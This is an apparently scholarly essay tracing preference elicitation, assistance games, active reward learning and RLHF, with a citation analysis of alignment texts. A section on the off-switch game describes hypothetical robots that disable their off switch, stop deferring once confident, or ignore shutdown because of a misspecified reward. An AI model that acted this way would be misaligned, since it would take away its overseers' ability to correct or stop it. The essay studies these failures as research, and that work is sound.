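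Rob faces the same decision as the elicitation program that had to choose between option A, worth 0.6, and option B, worth anything from 0 to 1. The advantage of A over B is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6, and asking about B raised the expected value by 0.08. Rob's range and gain are these figures multiplied by 100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised the general principle, and call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information never has a negative expected value. They applied it in a new place, the machine's own off switch, where the old result about when to ask gives the machine a reason to accept being stopped.

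The human's decision has to depend on U for this to work. If the human let the action go ahead with a fixed probability p, regardless of its merits, waiting would be worth p times the average of U, which is never better than the robot's best alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who make mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. They suppose that the human allows the action with probability

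π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, the human would wrongly approve a hotel worth −2 about 45% of the time, but one worth −20 only about 12% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting becomes

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty, and is larger when the human's decisions respond strongly to U. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery is fairly sure what to do and has an unreliable passenger, so it has good reason not to offer the child an off switch.

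Designers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value for its owner. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### What happens when the robot stops learning

The best-known objection concerns what the robot does once it has learned all it can. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's answer to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley. In the post's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. It has a reason to ask people about the colour but none to let them stop it making paperclips, because it doesn't think they could be telling it anything new.

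The formula for Δ shows how the incentive disappears. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, a gain of 0.5. If Rob narrows the range to between 30 and 50, the gain is zero. A powerful machine might reach that point by studying people in other ways, without having to let them switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a similar possibility in their conclusion. In their model, the human's decision is the only source of information, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information itself and then decide what to do.

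One reply is that a robot that has learned correctly is right to stop asking. Elicitation programs also stop when no further answer could improve the decision, which nobody regards as a fault. If Rob knows that Alice would like the hotel, Alice loses nothing when Rob books it. This is a good reply, but it leaves the objection standing when the robot is confident of something false, and people want an off switch mainly for those cases.

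Carey (2017) built an example of such a case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, with both values of θ equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 54 when θ is 1. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. In 5% of games this loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No game is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

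Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do better by ignoring it. The theorem about waiting doesn't apply, since it assumes that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct given its evidence. Carey found that hard-coding the robot to obey the command would raise the average to 0.9. But if the robot could avoid situations where the command works, it would, and the average would become negative again.

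Soares's example of animatronic figures raises the same difficulty. Making the human a player in the game helps the robot learn about the possibilities on its list, but doesn't add missing ones, such as the possibility that brains matter.

Neth raises two further doubts. The first is that some agents don't value information. The theorem assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Doing this exactly takes too much computation for any realistic machine. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can be better off, by their own standards, without free information. Wang and Boutilier's cautious program similarly stopped asking questions when it judged each one by its less helpful answer.

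The second doubt is that the robot may misunderstand the human. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, but mistakes Alice's yes for no, or her no for yes, 2% of the time. Obeying the answer it hears is then worth 39.68, less than the 40 it gets from booking at once. Rob would lose nothing by listening to Alice, but it would book the hotel even after hearing a no. Learning from people is therefore different from deferring to them, although the original game makes them look the same.

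*Human Control* (2023) makes the requirements of the off-switch result more precise by proving that four conditions together are enough for a CIRL agent to shut down when it should. Two of these are that the human never requests a shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the human has observed. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result assumes a machine that already tries to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to build reliably.

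### From two recipes to Minecraft

The first CIRL games were tiny because in larger games the coordinator has too many instructions to choose from. Each instruction contains an action for the robot and a rule that gives the human an action for every possible θ, so there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| instructions. If each player has three actions, there are 27 instructions with two possible reward functions and 177,147 with ten.

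Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed the human's rules from this count in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The human knows θ, so once the planner has a plan for the robot, it can work out the human's best action under each θ. The planner then has to search only the robot's |Aᴿ| actions. The method also works for humans who make mistakes, as long as they tend to choose actions by value.

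Malik and colleagues tested the new method on a game in which a human and a robot prepare a meal and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six in about 0.3 seconds.

Larger games also produced more interesting teaching. In one, the human wants either a sandwich, made from one portion of meat and two of bread, or a soup that also needs tomatoes. If the human wants soup, they start with the tomatoes. If they want a sandwich, they do nothing on the first turn. Someone cooking alone would waste a turn by waiting, but here the robot can infer from it that the human doesn't want soup. Pairs that used such signals always made the right dish, while pairs in which the human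 acted as if alone failed up to half the time. A very preliminary study suggested that real people also teach when they work with a robot, but the main results came from simulated humans.

These games still had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house. The building site has 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible houses at more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Each correct change to the site earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

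Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so the safest policy was to let the human do the building. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made it slightly more active, but they warn that such an assistant might obstruct the human so that it could place the blocks itself.

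They separated learning what the human wants from deciding how to help. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search ahead because it is given the rules and the winning conditions. An assistant isn't given the goal or the human's next action, so AssistanceZero's network predicts both. It estimates the probability of each type of block at each position in the building, and the search scores actions by their average reward under those estimates. Because the score is a sum over positions, as in Keeney and Raiffa's additive utility functions, the assistant doesn't have to list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

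The assistant also needs a realistic model of the person it is helping. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared several models of their behaviour. Models that maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. A model that only imitated people predicted them well but built too slowly. Assistants trained with a model that combined imitation and planning performed best.

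With that simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26% of each house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, such as when someone broke one or two misplaced blocks and it would then remove others like them.

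This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large set of goals. It is weaker evidence that they would replace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with an RLHF assistant. AssistanceZero could only move, build, break blocks or wait. It could not ask questions, so it learned about the plan only by watching the human build.

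Recent work on assistance games for language models has returned to asking the user questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the user's intention is hidden. Its system, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several things the user might mean and to score how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts possible questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how much each answer would improve its response. It asks a question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's effort in reading and answering it. If the user can correct a bad response afterwards, REVOIR treats the correction as another source of information and asks fewer questions.

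In one test, REVOIR planned household tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of some users' preferences, it satisfied 59% of preferences for those users and 56% for new ones. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50%. The examples serve the same purpose as the earlier patients' records in the prenatal testing program. A model trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, a version that chose questions to reduce uncertainty as much as possible gave answers of similar quality but asked more questions. This is like asking whether u is above 0.5 when the decision depends on whether it is above 0.6, because the answer can reduce uncertainty without helping the decision.

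REVOIR estimates the value of a question as if it would act immediately after the answer, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge is short-sighted. Chajewska and colleagues had made the same simplification in 2000, and Boutilier's ring example had shown how it can fail. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instead trains a language model with a reward given only after a simulated user has answered a fixed number of questions, so a question can be rewarded for making a later one useful. A second version uses an unknown time limit, in the hope that the model will learn to ask its most valuable questions first.

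## Active reward learning and human comparisons, 2011 to 2026

By 2012, roboticists had borrowed a rule from elicitation researchers for choosing which questions to ask. They wanted to teach robots skills for which nobody could write a reward function or give a good demonstration. Their approach, active reward learning, influenced a 2017 experiment by alignment researchers that became a model for RLHF. Language-model assistants that weigh up a question before asking it are more recent.

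### Ranking a robot's attempts

People who program swarms of robots can describe what the whole swarm should do, but they can't specify what reward each robot should get or easily demonstrate the behaviour. They can still watch two attempts and pick the better one. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) presents a learning algorithm that needs only such judgements. The robot shows an expert one attempt at a time, and the expert says whether it beats the best attempt so far.

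In a 2011 version, the robot chose its next attempt with a makeshift score that combined expected quality with difference from earlier attempts. For APRIL, the researchers adapted a rule from a 2010 paper by Viappiani and Boutilier, and they credit preference elicitation as their inspiration. Suppose a list of numbers u describes an attempt, and the expert values the attempt at w · u, a weighted sum with unknown weights w. Let u* be the best attempt so far. The expected utility of selection of a new attempt x is

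EUS(x) = E[ max(w · uₓ, w · u*) ],

where the average covers all the weights that fit the expert's rankings.

The robot keeps whichever attempt the expert prefers, so the formula averages the value of the better one. For the earlier choice between option A, worth 0.6, and option B, worth anything from 0 to 1, that average is 0.68. Subtracting A's 0.6 leaves 0.08, the expected value of information from asking about B.

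Akrour and colleagues could not compute this average exactly. Their robots' policies were small neural networks with 37 or 397 parameters, and the weights ranged over a large continuous space. They replaced the average with two representative sets of weights, one for each answer the expert might give. They estimated the probability of each answer from how tightly the rankings would constrain the weights if the expert gave that answer. This approximation is not guaranteed to come close to the best choice, but it worked well on artificial problems with 10 to 100 weights.

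They tested APRIL against inverse reinforcement learning on two standard problems, using simulated experts. In one, a car has to reach the top of a hill as quickly as possible. In the other, a doctor sets a cancer patient's drug dose over 12 months to keep both the tumour and the toxicity small. Inverse reinforcement learning started from an expert demonstration and found the best policy after about seven rounds for the car and two for the patient. APRIL had no demonstration and caught up after 15 rounds in both cases, so it needed only 15 yes-or-no answers to make up for the missing demonstration. However, the simulated experts never got tired or confused, as real ones might.

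APRIL also relaxed the elicitation programs' requirement that designers list the attributes of each option in advance. Its robot groups its own sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes an attempt by the share of time it spends in each cluster. It adds a cluster when it encounters a new situation. It still can't value anything its sensors don't register, so it would not have discovered Soares's question about whether brains matter.

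### Rating grasps

An expert who only says "better" or "worse" provides at most one bit of information per answer. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) asked for numerical ratings instead, citing psychological experiments in which people could distinguish more than two levels. Because people's ratings are noisy, their robot treated each one as the true reward plus a random error.

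The robot models the reward with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts both the reward of an outcome o, written μ(o), and the uncertainty of that prediction, σ(o). After each round of practice, it looks for an outcome worth showing to the expert. One of the rules it can use is the probability of improvement,

PI(o) = Φ( (μ(o) − r* − ξ) / σ(o) ),

where r* is the reward of the best outcome so far, ξ is a small margin, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The robot picks the outcome with the highest score, but requests a rating only if

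σ(o) / √β > λ,

where √β is the typical size of the expert's errors and λ is a threshold. If the expert has already rated the top-scoring outcome, the robot asks nothing and goes back to practising.

Daniel and colleagues took these scores from Bayesian optimisation, a set of methods for finding the best setting of a system that is expensive to test, rather than from utility elicitation. But another score they tried, expected improvement, is very similar to the elicitation researchers' measure. It averages how much a new outcome might beat the best one, counting a worse outcome as zero. For options A and B, without the small margin, it is 0.08, exactly the expected value of information. The probability of improvement would be 0.4, because it ignores how much better B might be.

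In simulations, the probability of improvement led to slightly worse final performance than the other rules but needed the fewest ratings, so the researchers used it on a real robot. The robot had to use its five-fingered hand to pick up a small box filled with metal bars, without seeing it. In three trials of about 150 grasps each, it learned to lift the box after 6, 12 and 27 ratings. A thumb joint failed during the last trial, and the robot requested more ratings while it searched for another grip. Using only the ratings from the first trial, it then learned to grasp a pestle. With a simple hand-written reward function, the robot also learned to lift the box, but not to keep it upright.

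The threshold is a practical way to limit the expert's work, but it compares uncertainty with rating error, not with the loss from acting on a mistaken reward. A follow-up paper, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015), added a rule based on how much a rating is expected to change the robot's policy. This is closer to the principle that a question matters only if it can change the decision. But a change in policy isn't always an improvement, and even a large change may gain little.

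### Choosing between two drives

A self-driving car can learn from its owner's driving, but the owner may not want it to drive the way they do. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare two short drives that began in the same position, with another car following the same path in both. Their program creates each pair from scratch, so the comparisons can include near-collisions, which rarely occur in recorded traffic.

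The reward for a drive is again a weighted sum, this time of five features: keeping to the road, staying in lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. For a person with weights w, let p_A(w) be the probability of preferring drive A and p_B(w) the probability of preferring drive B. The program chooses the pair that maximises

min{ E[1 − p_A(w)], E[1 − p_B(w)] }.

Each term measures how much probability one of the answers would remove from the possible weights, so the method is called volume removal. The average of 1 − p_A(w) is the overall probability that the person will prefer B, so the program searches for a question whose two answers are equally likely.

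As in the example with options A and B, the question with the most even split isn't always the one that helps the decision most. The rule makes more sense for a car that will use the weights in many situations, since its designers can't know in advance which decisions will depend on those weights.

Sadigh and colleagues tested the program on a simulated driver with hidden weights. After 200 questions, its estimates were close to the true weights, and it learned significantly faster than versions that chose scenarios at random or searched a fixed list of pairs. In a study with people, the program started from a reference estimate and adjusted it after ten answers from each person. Participants preferred drives based on the resulting weights to drives based on altered ones. But most participants had very similar weights, so the study doesn't show that ten questions can capture an individual's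 taste.

The researchers say their method builds on label ranking, a part of preference learning. They mention utility elicitation only in passing, through a survey by Braziunas, and do not use its rules for choosing questions. Two years later, *Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, proved that volume removal gives the highest possible score to a useless question. If a robot shows someone two identical drives, each answer has a probability of exactly one half, which maximizes the score. The method had worked only because the computer's search usually stopped at a lower-scoring question.

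Even then, many of the questions were hard to answer. A household robot unsure how fast to move might ask whether its owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Bıyık and colleagues replaced the rule with information gain,

I(Q) = H(answer | Q) − E[ H(answer | w, Q) ],

where H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer to question Q, and the second is the person's own uncertainty when answering. For two identical drives, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If half of all possible owners would certainly choose one drive and the other half would certainly choose the other, the gain is a full bit.

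Across four tasks, the new rule reduced simulated users' average number of wrong answers from 5.1–6.0 to 2.8–3.5. People also found its questions easier, both in simulations (15 participants) and with a real robot (12 participants). The robot could subtract the burden of answering a question from what it would gain from the answer, and stop when no question was worth asking. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, under some assumptions, stopping then is the best choice even if the robot considers longer series of questions.

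The rule that APRIL took from Viappiani and Boutilier already avoids the flaw. The better of two identical drives is worth no more than either of them, so comparing them adds nothing. Bıyık and colleagues cite both APRIL and the 2010 paper by Viappiani and Boutilier, but cite the latter for its model of how people answer questions, not its rule for choosing them. Unlike that rule, information gain counts every bit of information about the weights equally, even if it has no effect on how the robot should act.

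### Comparisons for deep reinforcement learning

Alignment researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind began using human comparisons on much larger problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the mismatch between human values and machines' objectives as one of their motives, citing Bostrom and Russell. They describe their method as a form of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. They also say it follows the same basic approach as APRIL and that its questions closely follow a 2012 design by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. Fern and Tadepalli had earlier worked on hidden-goal MDPs, so the 2017 paper drew on several older lines of research.

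A person watches two clips of the machine's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. They can also call it a tie or decline to compare them. A neural network learns to predict a reward r̂ for each moment, such that

Pr(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂₁) / [ exp(Σ r̂₁) + exp(Σ r̂₂) ],

where Σ r̂₁ and Σ r̂₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. Viappiani and Boutilier had used the same formula for shoppers, with a product's utility in place of a clip's total reward. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so even a very large difference produces the expected answer only 95% of the time. Another network learns to earn the predicted reward while people continue to compare clips.

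With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks, without access to the true reward. Results on Atari video games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers could recognise a good backflip but didn't know how to write a reward function for one.

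To choose its questions, the program trains three reward predictors on different random samples of the answers. It collects ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and scores each pair by

Var(P₁, P₂, P₃),

the variance of the three predicted probabilities that the person will prefer the first clip. Predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have a variance of about 0.11, while three predictions of 0.5 have none. The program therefore doesn't favour identical clips, as volume removal does. But the predictors may disagree about which of two clumsy movements is worse when the finished robot would make neither. The answer would then do little to improve the robot's behaviour.

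In their influential early paper on RLHF, Christiano and colleagues tested the disagreement rule by choosing pairs at random instead. On some tasks, the rule made performance worse. They call it a crude approximation and write: "Ideally, we would want to query based on the expected value of information", which is the elicitation researchers' measure. They cite APRIL and a 2016 paper on the cost of observing rewards for this idea, but leave it to future work.

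The timing of the questions mattered too. When people compared only clips from the beginning of training, the reward predictor had little information about situations that came up later. In the game Pong, the machine sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Having people compare clips throughout training helped prevent such failures, even without a sophisticated rule for choosing each pair.

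### Why bulk collection won

Human comparisons were cheap, which was one reason not to pursue better questions. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours, which would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than one cent each. The computing cost about $25. Halving the number of comparisons by asking better questions would have saved $18, and they concluded that further reductions already brought diminishing returns. The prenatal interviewers, by contrast, covered about ten outcomes an hour.

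Companies that later used RLHF to train chatbots mostly collected comparisons in large batches from paid workers. The low price of an answer and the need for many people to work at once probably encouraged this. A program that adapts each question to the last answer has to wait for it and update its model before continuing, while hundreds of workers can go through a prepared list in parallel. Roboticists faced a smaller version of the problem, because a well-chosen question takes time to compute. Some had their programs generate several questions at once, accepting that they would need more answers in total.

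The expected value of information is also much harder to compute for a chatbot than for a decision tree. An exact calculation would have to predict how the chatbot would behave after further training on each possible answer, which would take far more computation than an extra comparison is worth. Developers can also reuse a stored batch of comparisons for another model, whereas questions chosen for one model's uncertainties may be less useful for the next.

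Large batches made it practical to train reward models with very few assumptions about what people value. Boutilier and colleagues needed a list of 26 attributes to describe a rental car, but a neural network can learn directly from images or text, and can learn preferences that no simple weighted sum could express. Learning directly from text matters for chatbots because nobody could list all the attributes of a good answer.

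With this approach, developers no longer had the elicitation programs' estimates of the expected or maximum loss from a recommendation. A reward model may predict people's choices accurately on average without providing either estimate. A random batch may also contain few examples of a rare but disastrous mistake, whereas a program that computed the value of information could select a question about it because the possible loss was so large.

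Pooling answers from many people also hides differences between them. Suppose 60% of workers prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The comparison formula fits these choices by giving short answers a reward about 0.41 higher, as if everyone mildly preferred them and sometimes chose by mistake. A chatbot trained to maximise that reward would give everyone short answers. Chajewska and Koller's approach would treat the two groups as different types, and a program could then ask a new user a question to find out which type they were.

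### Forty questions about heart transplants

Collecting answers in bulk is less attractive when a system serves one person or when each answer takes careful thought. REVOIR, for example, returned to the expected value of information for conversations with a single user. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) also returned to an earlier approach, choosing questions one at a time, for the public policy that allocates donor hearts in the United States.

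In earlier studies of organ allocation, researchers often asked people which of two patients should get priority. Zilberstein and colleagues object that this confuses means with ends, because people have to guess how a rule about individual patients would affect the whole system. Regan and Boutilier had raised a similar concern about people confusing the reward for a step with its long-term value. In the new study, people instead compare the results of two allocation systems, and a computer works out how to achieve the results they prefer.

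In one example, option B would gain 10.4 years of life per donor heart instead of 9.7 and raise one-year survival on the waiting list from 53.5% to 67.4%. But it would reduce the share of socio-economically disadvantaged patients who get a transplant from 62.6% to 57.2%. The comparison also covers the overall transplant rate, the rate for patients who are biologically hard to match, and the distance each heart travels. Respondents can choose either option or say it is too close to call.

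The researchers assume that each person has an additive utility function, a weighted sum of these six results. They prove that an assumption like this is necessary. If they assumed only that people want more of each good result, finding the best compromise between just two people could require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of results.

If someone prefers results x to results y, their weights must satisfy w · (x − y) ≥ 0, and the program can discard any weights that don't. For up to 30 questions, it chooses comparisons that cut through the middle of the remaining set. If the weights are still too uncertain, it has the person compare a sample of possible results until it can rank them, then discards options that are provably not the best. This second phase is slower on its own, but it guarantees a limit on the expected number of questions.

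In simulations, the combined method needed fewer questions than a version of minimax regret adapted from a 2004 paper by Boutilier and others. Zilberstein and colleagues had changed it to recover the weights accurately, so the comparison did not test minimax regret at its original task of finding a good option. Their paper cites Chajewska and Boutilier on elicitation and Sadigh and Bıyık on learning from comparisons, and describes its aim as aligning AI with human values.

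The 26 people who completed the study, all from academic communities, answered between 17 and 74 questions, or 39.8 on average. Chajewska's program had never needed more than 16, partly because it ignored anything that could not change its recommendation. The new program asks more because its designers wanted weights that would remain useful if the supply of hearts or the available policies changed. The extra questions may have discouraged some people. Those who gave up did so after 8.3 questions on average, and the researchers excluded them.

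Each remaining person then answered ten more questions, chosen at random. Their estimated weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding those that people had called too close to call. Thirteen of them had also explained some of their choices, so the researchers gave those people's answers and explanations to language models. The best language model predicted 79.2% of this group's answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. The difference was only four answers out of 130, which is slim evidence that the weighted sum is better, but the explanations clearly didn't give the language models much of an advantage.

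On average, people gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list. No other outcome averaged more than 0.12. The researchers used records from January to March 2019 to train an allocation policy to maximize utility under these average weights, then tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. It achieved 95% of the utility of an ideal policy with advance information about which patients and hearts would arrive, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

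Most of that improvement didn't depend on the detailed weights. A simple policy that always chose the patient with the most years of life to gain achieved 92%. The elicited weights made more difference to who received the hearts. Under the trained policy, 66.2% of socio-economically disadvantaged patients got a transplant, compared with 60.8% under the simple one, though the two policies gained almost the same number of life years. All these scores use the average weights of 26 academics, so they measure how well each policy serves that group's priorities. Patients and surgeons might have different priorities, and the current policy's designers weren't trying to maximise this sum.

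## What the reference lists show

The heart transplant study drew on both elicitation research and alignment work. The examples so far suggest that earlier alignment writers rarely connected the two, but those examples may not be representative. The reference lists of seven prominent texts from 2011 to 2017 allow a more systematic check.

All seven discuss how a machine could learn what people value, or recommend reading on the subject, so elicitation research would be more relevant to them than to most alignment writing. Five have already been mentioned: Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, the chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm, the value learning report by Soares, the paper on CIRL by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and the one on human comparisons by Christiano and colleagues. The sixth, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014),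 sets out MIRI's overall research agenda. The seventh, the *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, is a reading list from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The center published it in December 2016, four months after opening, according to *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

In the table, papers such as APRIL, in which a robot learns from a person's rankings, count as preference learning. The row for the Berkeley list covers only that list's "Preference Inference" section.

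| Text | Year | Works listed | Elicitation in decision analysis | AI research on elicitation | Preference learning | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning What to Value* | 2011 | 8 | No | No | No | No |
| Muehlhauser and Helm | 2012 | About 185 | Keeney and Raiffa, but only on voting | Only general works, and one on learning utilities from behaviour | Yes | No |
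| Soares and Fallenstein | 2014 | 56 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Soares | 2015 | 20 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | 2016 | 26 | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* | 2016 | 17 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | 45 | No | Mentioned, but not cited | Yes | Yes |

None of the seven cites Chajewska or any of Boutilier's papers on elicitation. Five cite work on inverse reinforcement learning, and all five include Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. So these writers did cite university research on learning what people want, but mostly from one branch of it.

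### What the writers cited instead

Dewey's eight references include I. J. Good's 1965 essay on the intelligence explosion, two works by Marcus Hutter on idealised agents, and two by Steve Omohundro on self-improving machines. With so few references, the absence of utility elicitation means little. Dewey also left out inverse reinforcement learning, which was then eleven years old and at least as relevant, so elicitation was not the only relevant subject missing.

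Dewey did cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which explains how to measure someone's utilities by offering them lotteries. Two of the other texts cite it for different purposes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow its example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and so keeps dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. Muehlhauser and Helm cite it for the danger that a machine told to minimise suffering would kill everyone. The Berkeley center recommends the textbook's first 17 chapters, which include the one on utilities. All these writers therefore had easy access to the basic idea of elicitation, but the textbook is too general for citing it to count as citing the research.

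Muehlhauser and Helm come closest to an exception. Besides the works on preferences described earlier, they cite *Preference Learning*, a 2010 book edited by Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier, and suggest that this field "may provide a way forward". None of their references covers how to choose which questions to ask a person, but several would have led a curious reader to work that does.

MIRI's next two texts on the subject did not take up these references. Soares and Fallenstein cite another chapter that Muehlhauser co-wrote for the same book, but neither they nor Soares in his 2015 text cite the one he wrote with Helm. Both texts mention only inverse reinforcement learning as an existing technique for learning a person's preferences. Whoever wrote the "Not really" reply on LessWrong knew of little relevant research on preference learning, although two people at the same institute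 had recommended the field three years earlier. The institute had at least some of the references, but its later authors either didn't know of them or didn't think they were worth repeating.

Soares and Fallenstein cited decision theory, including work on rational choice by Richard Jeffrey, James Joyce and David Lewis, and a 1939 paper by Abraham Wald, a founder of statistical decision theory. They used this literature to ask how a machine should choose once it has a goal. Their list omits elicitation research, which used the same theory to find out what the goal should be.

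Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for related work in three places: inverse reinforcement learning, research on how to teach a learner efficiently, and the economics of incentives. The third led them to a 1975 management article titled "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". They cite Boutilier's 1999 paper because a game may have several equally good pairs of policies, and a person and a robot might each follow a policy from a different pair. This citation shows that they knew one of Boutilier's papers from a different line of research, but not that they knew the 2002 elicitation model, which is much closer to their own.

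Christiano and colleagues adopted the older field's name without citing its work. They use "Preference Elicitation" as the heading for their account of how people compare clips, and they acknowledge "a large literature on preference elicitation" in their conclusion, but neither passage has a reference. They do cite APRIL, which takes its rule for choosing questions from Viappiani and Boutilier. A reader could get from Christiano's paper to the elicitation literature in two steps, a link that a count of direct citations would not include.

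### Claims that little work existed

A missing reference is ambiguous, but some alignment writers also said that little research existed. Russell, for example, called uncertainty about objectives "relatively unstudied". Such statements are stronger evidence because readers can check them against what others had published.

Soares and Fallenstein deliberately limited their agenda to problems that few people were studying, which they described as "certainly not very crowded". They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because it already had a vibrant community. One of the problems they chose was ambiguity identification, which underlies Soares's example of wind and brains. To address it, they suggested generating questions that resemble earlier training examples but differ in the respect those examples leave unsettled.

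Soares and Fallenstein treated discovering a missing attribute and choosing which question to ask first as one open problem. Elicitation research offered no help with discovering a missing attribute, but researchers had been publishing for 14 years on how to choose the first question.

The 17 entries under "Preference Inference" in the Berkeley *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* are mostly about inverse reinforcement learning and related methods. The earliest is Kalman's 1964 paper on inverse optimal control. One entry, by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, is about an active form of inverse reinforcement learning that reduces ambiguity about a person's rewards. Another, by Daniel and colleagues in 2014, is about robots that ask for ratings. The compilers say it takes a good approach to learning reward functions and call it "one of the few such papers".

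Six months later, Christiano and colleagues described reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings as "a long line of work" and cited ten papers published between 2011 and 2016. The Berkeley compilers had included one of the ten under another heading. Ten papers in six years is a small literature, so "few" was a fair description of work on reinforcement learning, though it would not have been if the compilers had also counted research on asking people about their utilities, including Regan and Boutilier's work on asking about rewards.

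The compilers knew of decision analysis, since elsewhere they recommend a paper by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum that uses it to model how superintelligence might cause a catastrophe. Like Soares and Fallenstein, they found a use for the field's tools, but not for learning what people want.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan written mainly at DeepMind, defines the alignment problem as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. It credits Dewey with the first formal treatment of the problem. In the paper's version, an agent acts step by step in an environment and can also receive information from a user.

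Earlier models fit much of the definition that Leike and colleagues give. Boutilier's 2002 model covers an unknown utility function, though only for a single decision. The assistant that Fern and colleagues described in 2007 acts repeatedly for a user with a hidden goal. Dewey's formula is more general than either, and Dewey may have been the first to apply such a formula to machines far more intelligent than people. But under that definition, it is hard to see why the history should start in 2011.

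Leike and colleagues also review how users can communicate what they want. They list demonstrations, scores, feedback on actions, comparisons of trajectories and explicit objectives, with references for each, but not standard gambles or any other question from utility elicitation. When they suggest that people may reveal preferences more easily than state them, they cite the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 paper on revealed preference.

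### How much seven lists can show

Seven texts are too few to estimate how often alignment writers cited elicitation research. Suppose that 35% of all alignment texts did so. If someone picked seven at random, the probability that none of them would contain such a citation is

0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05.

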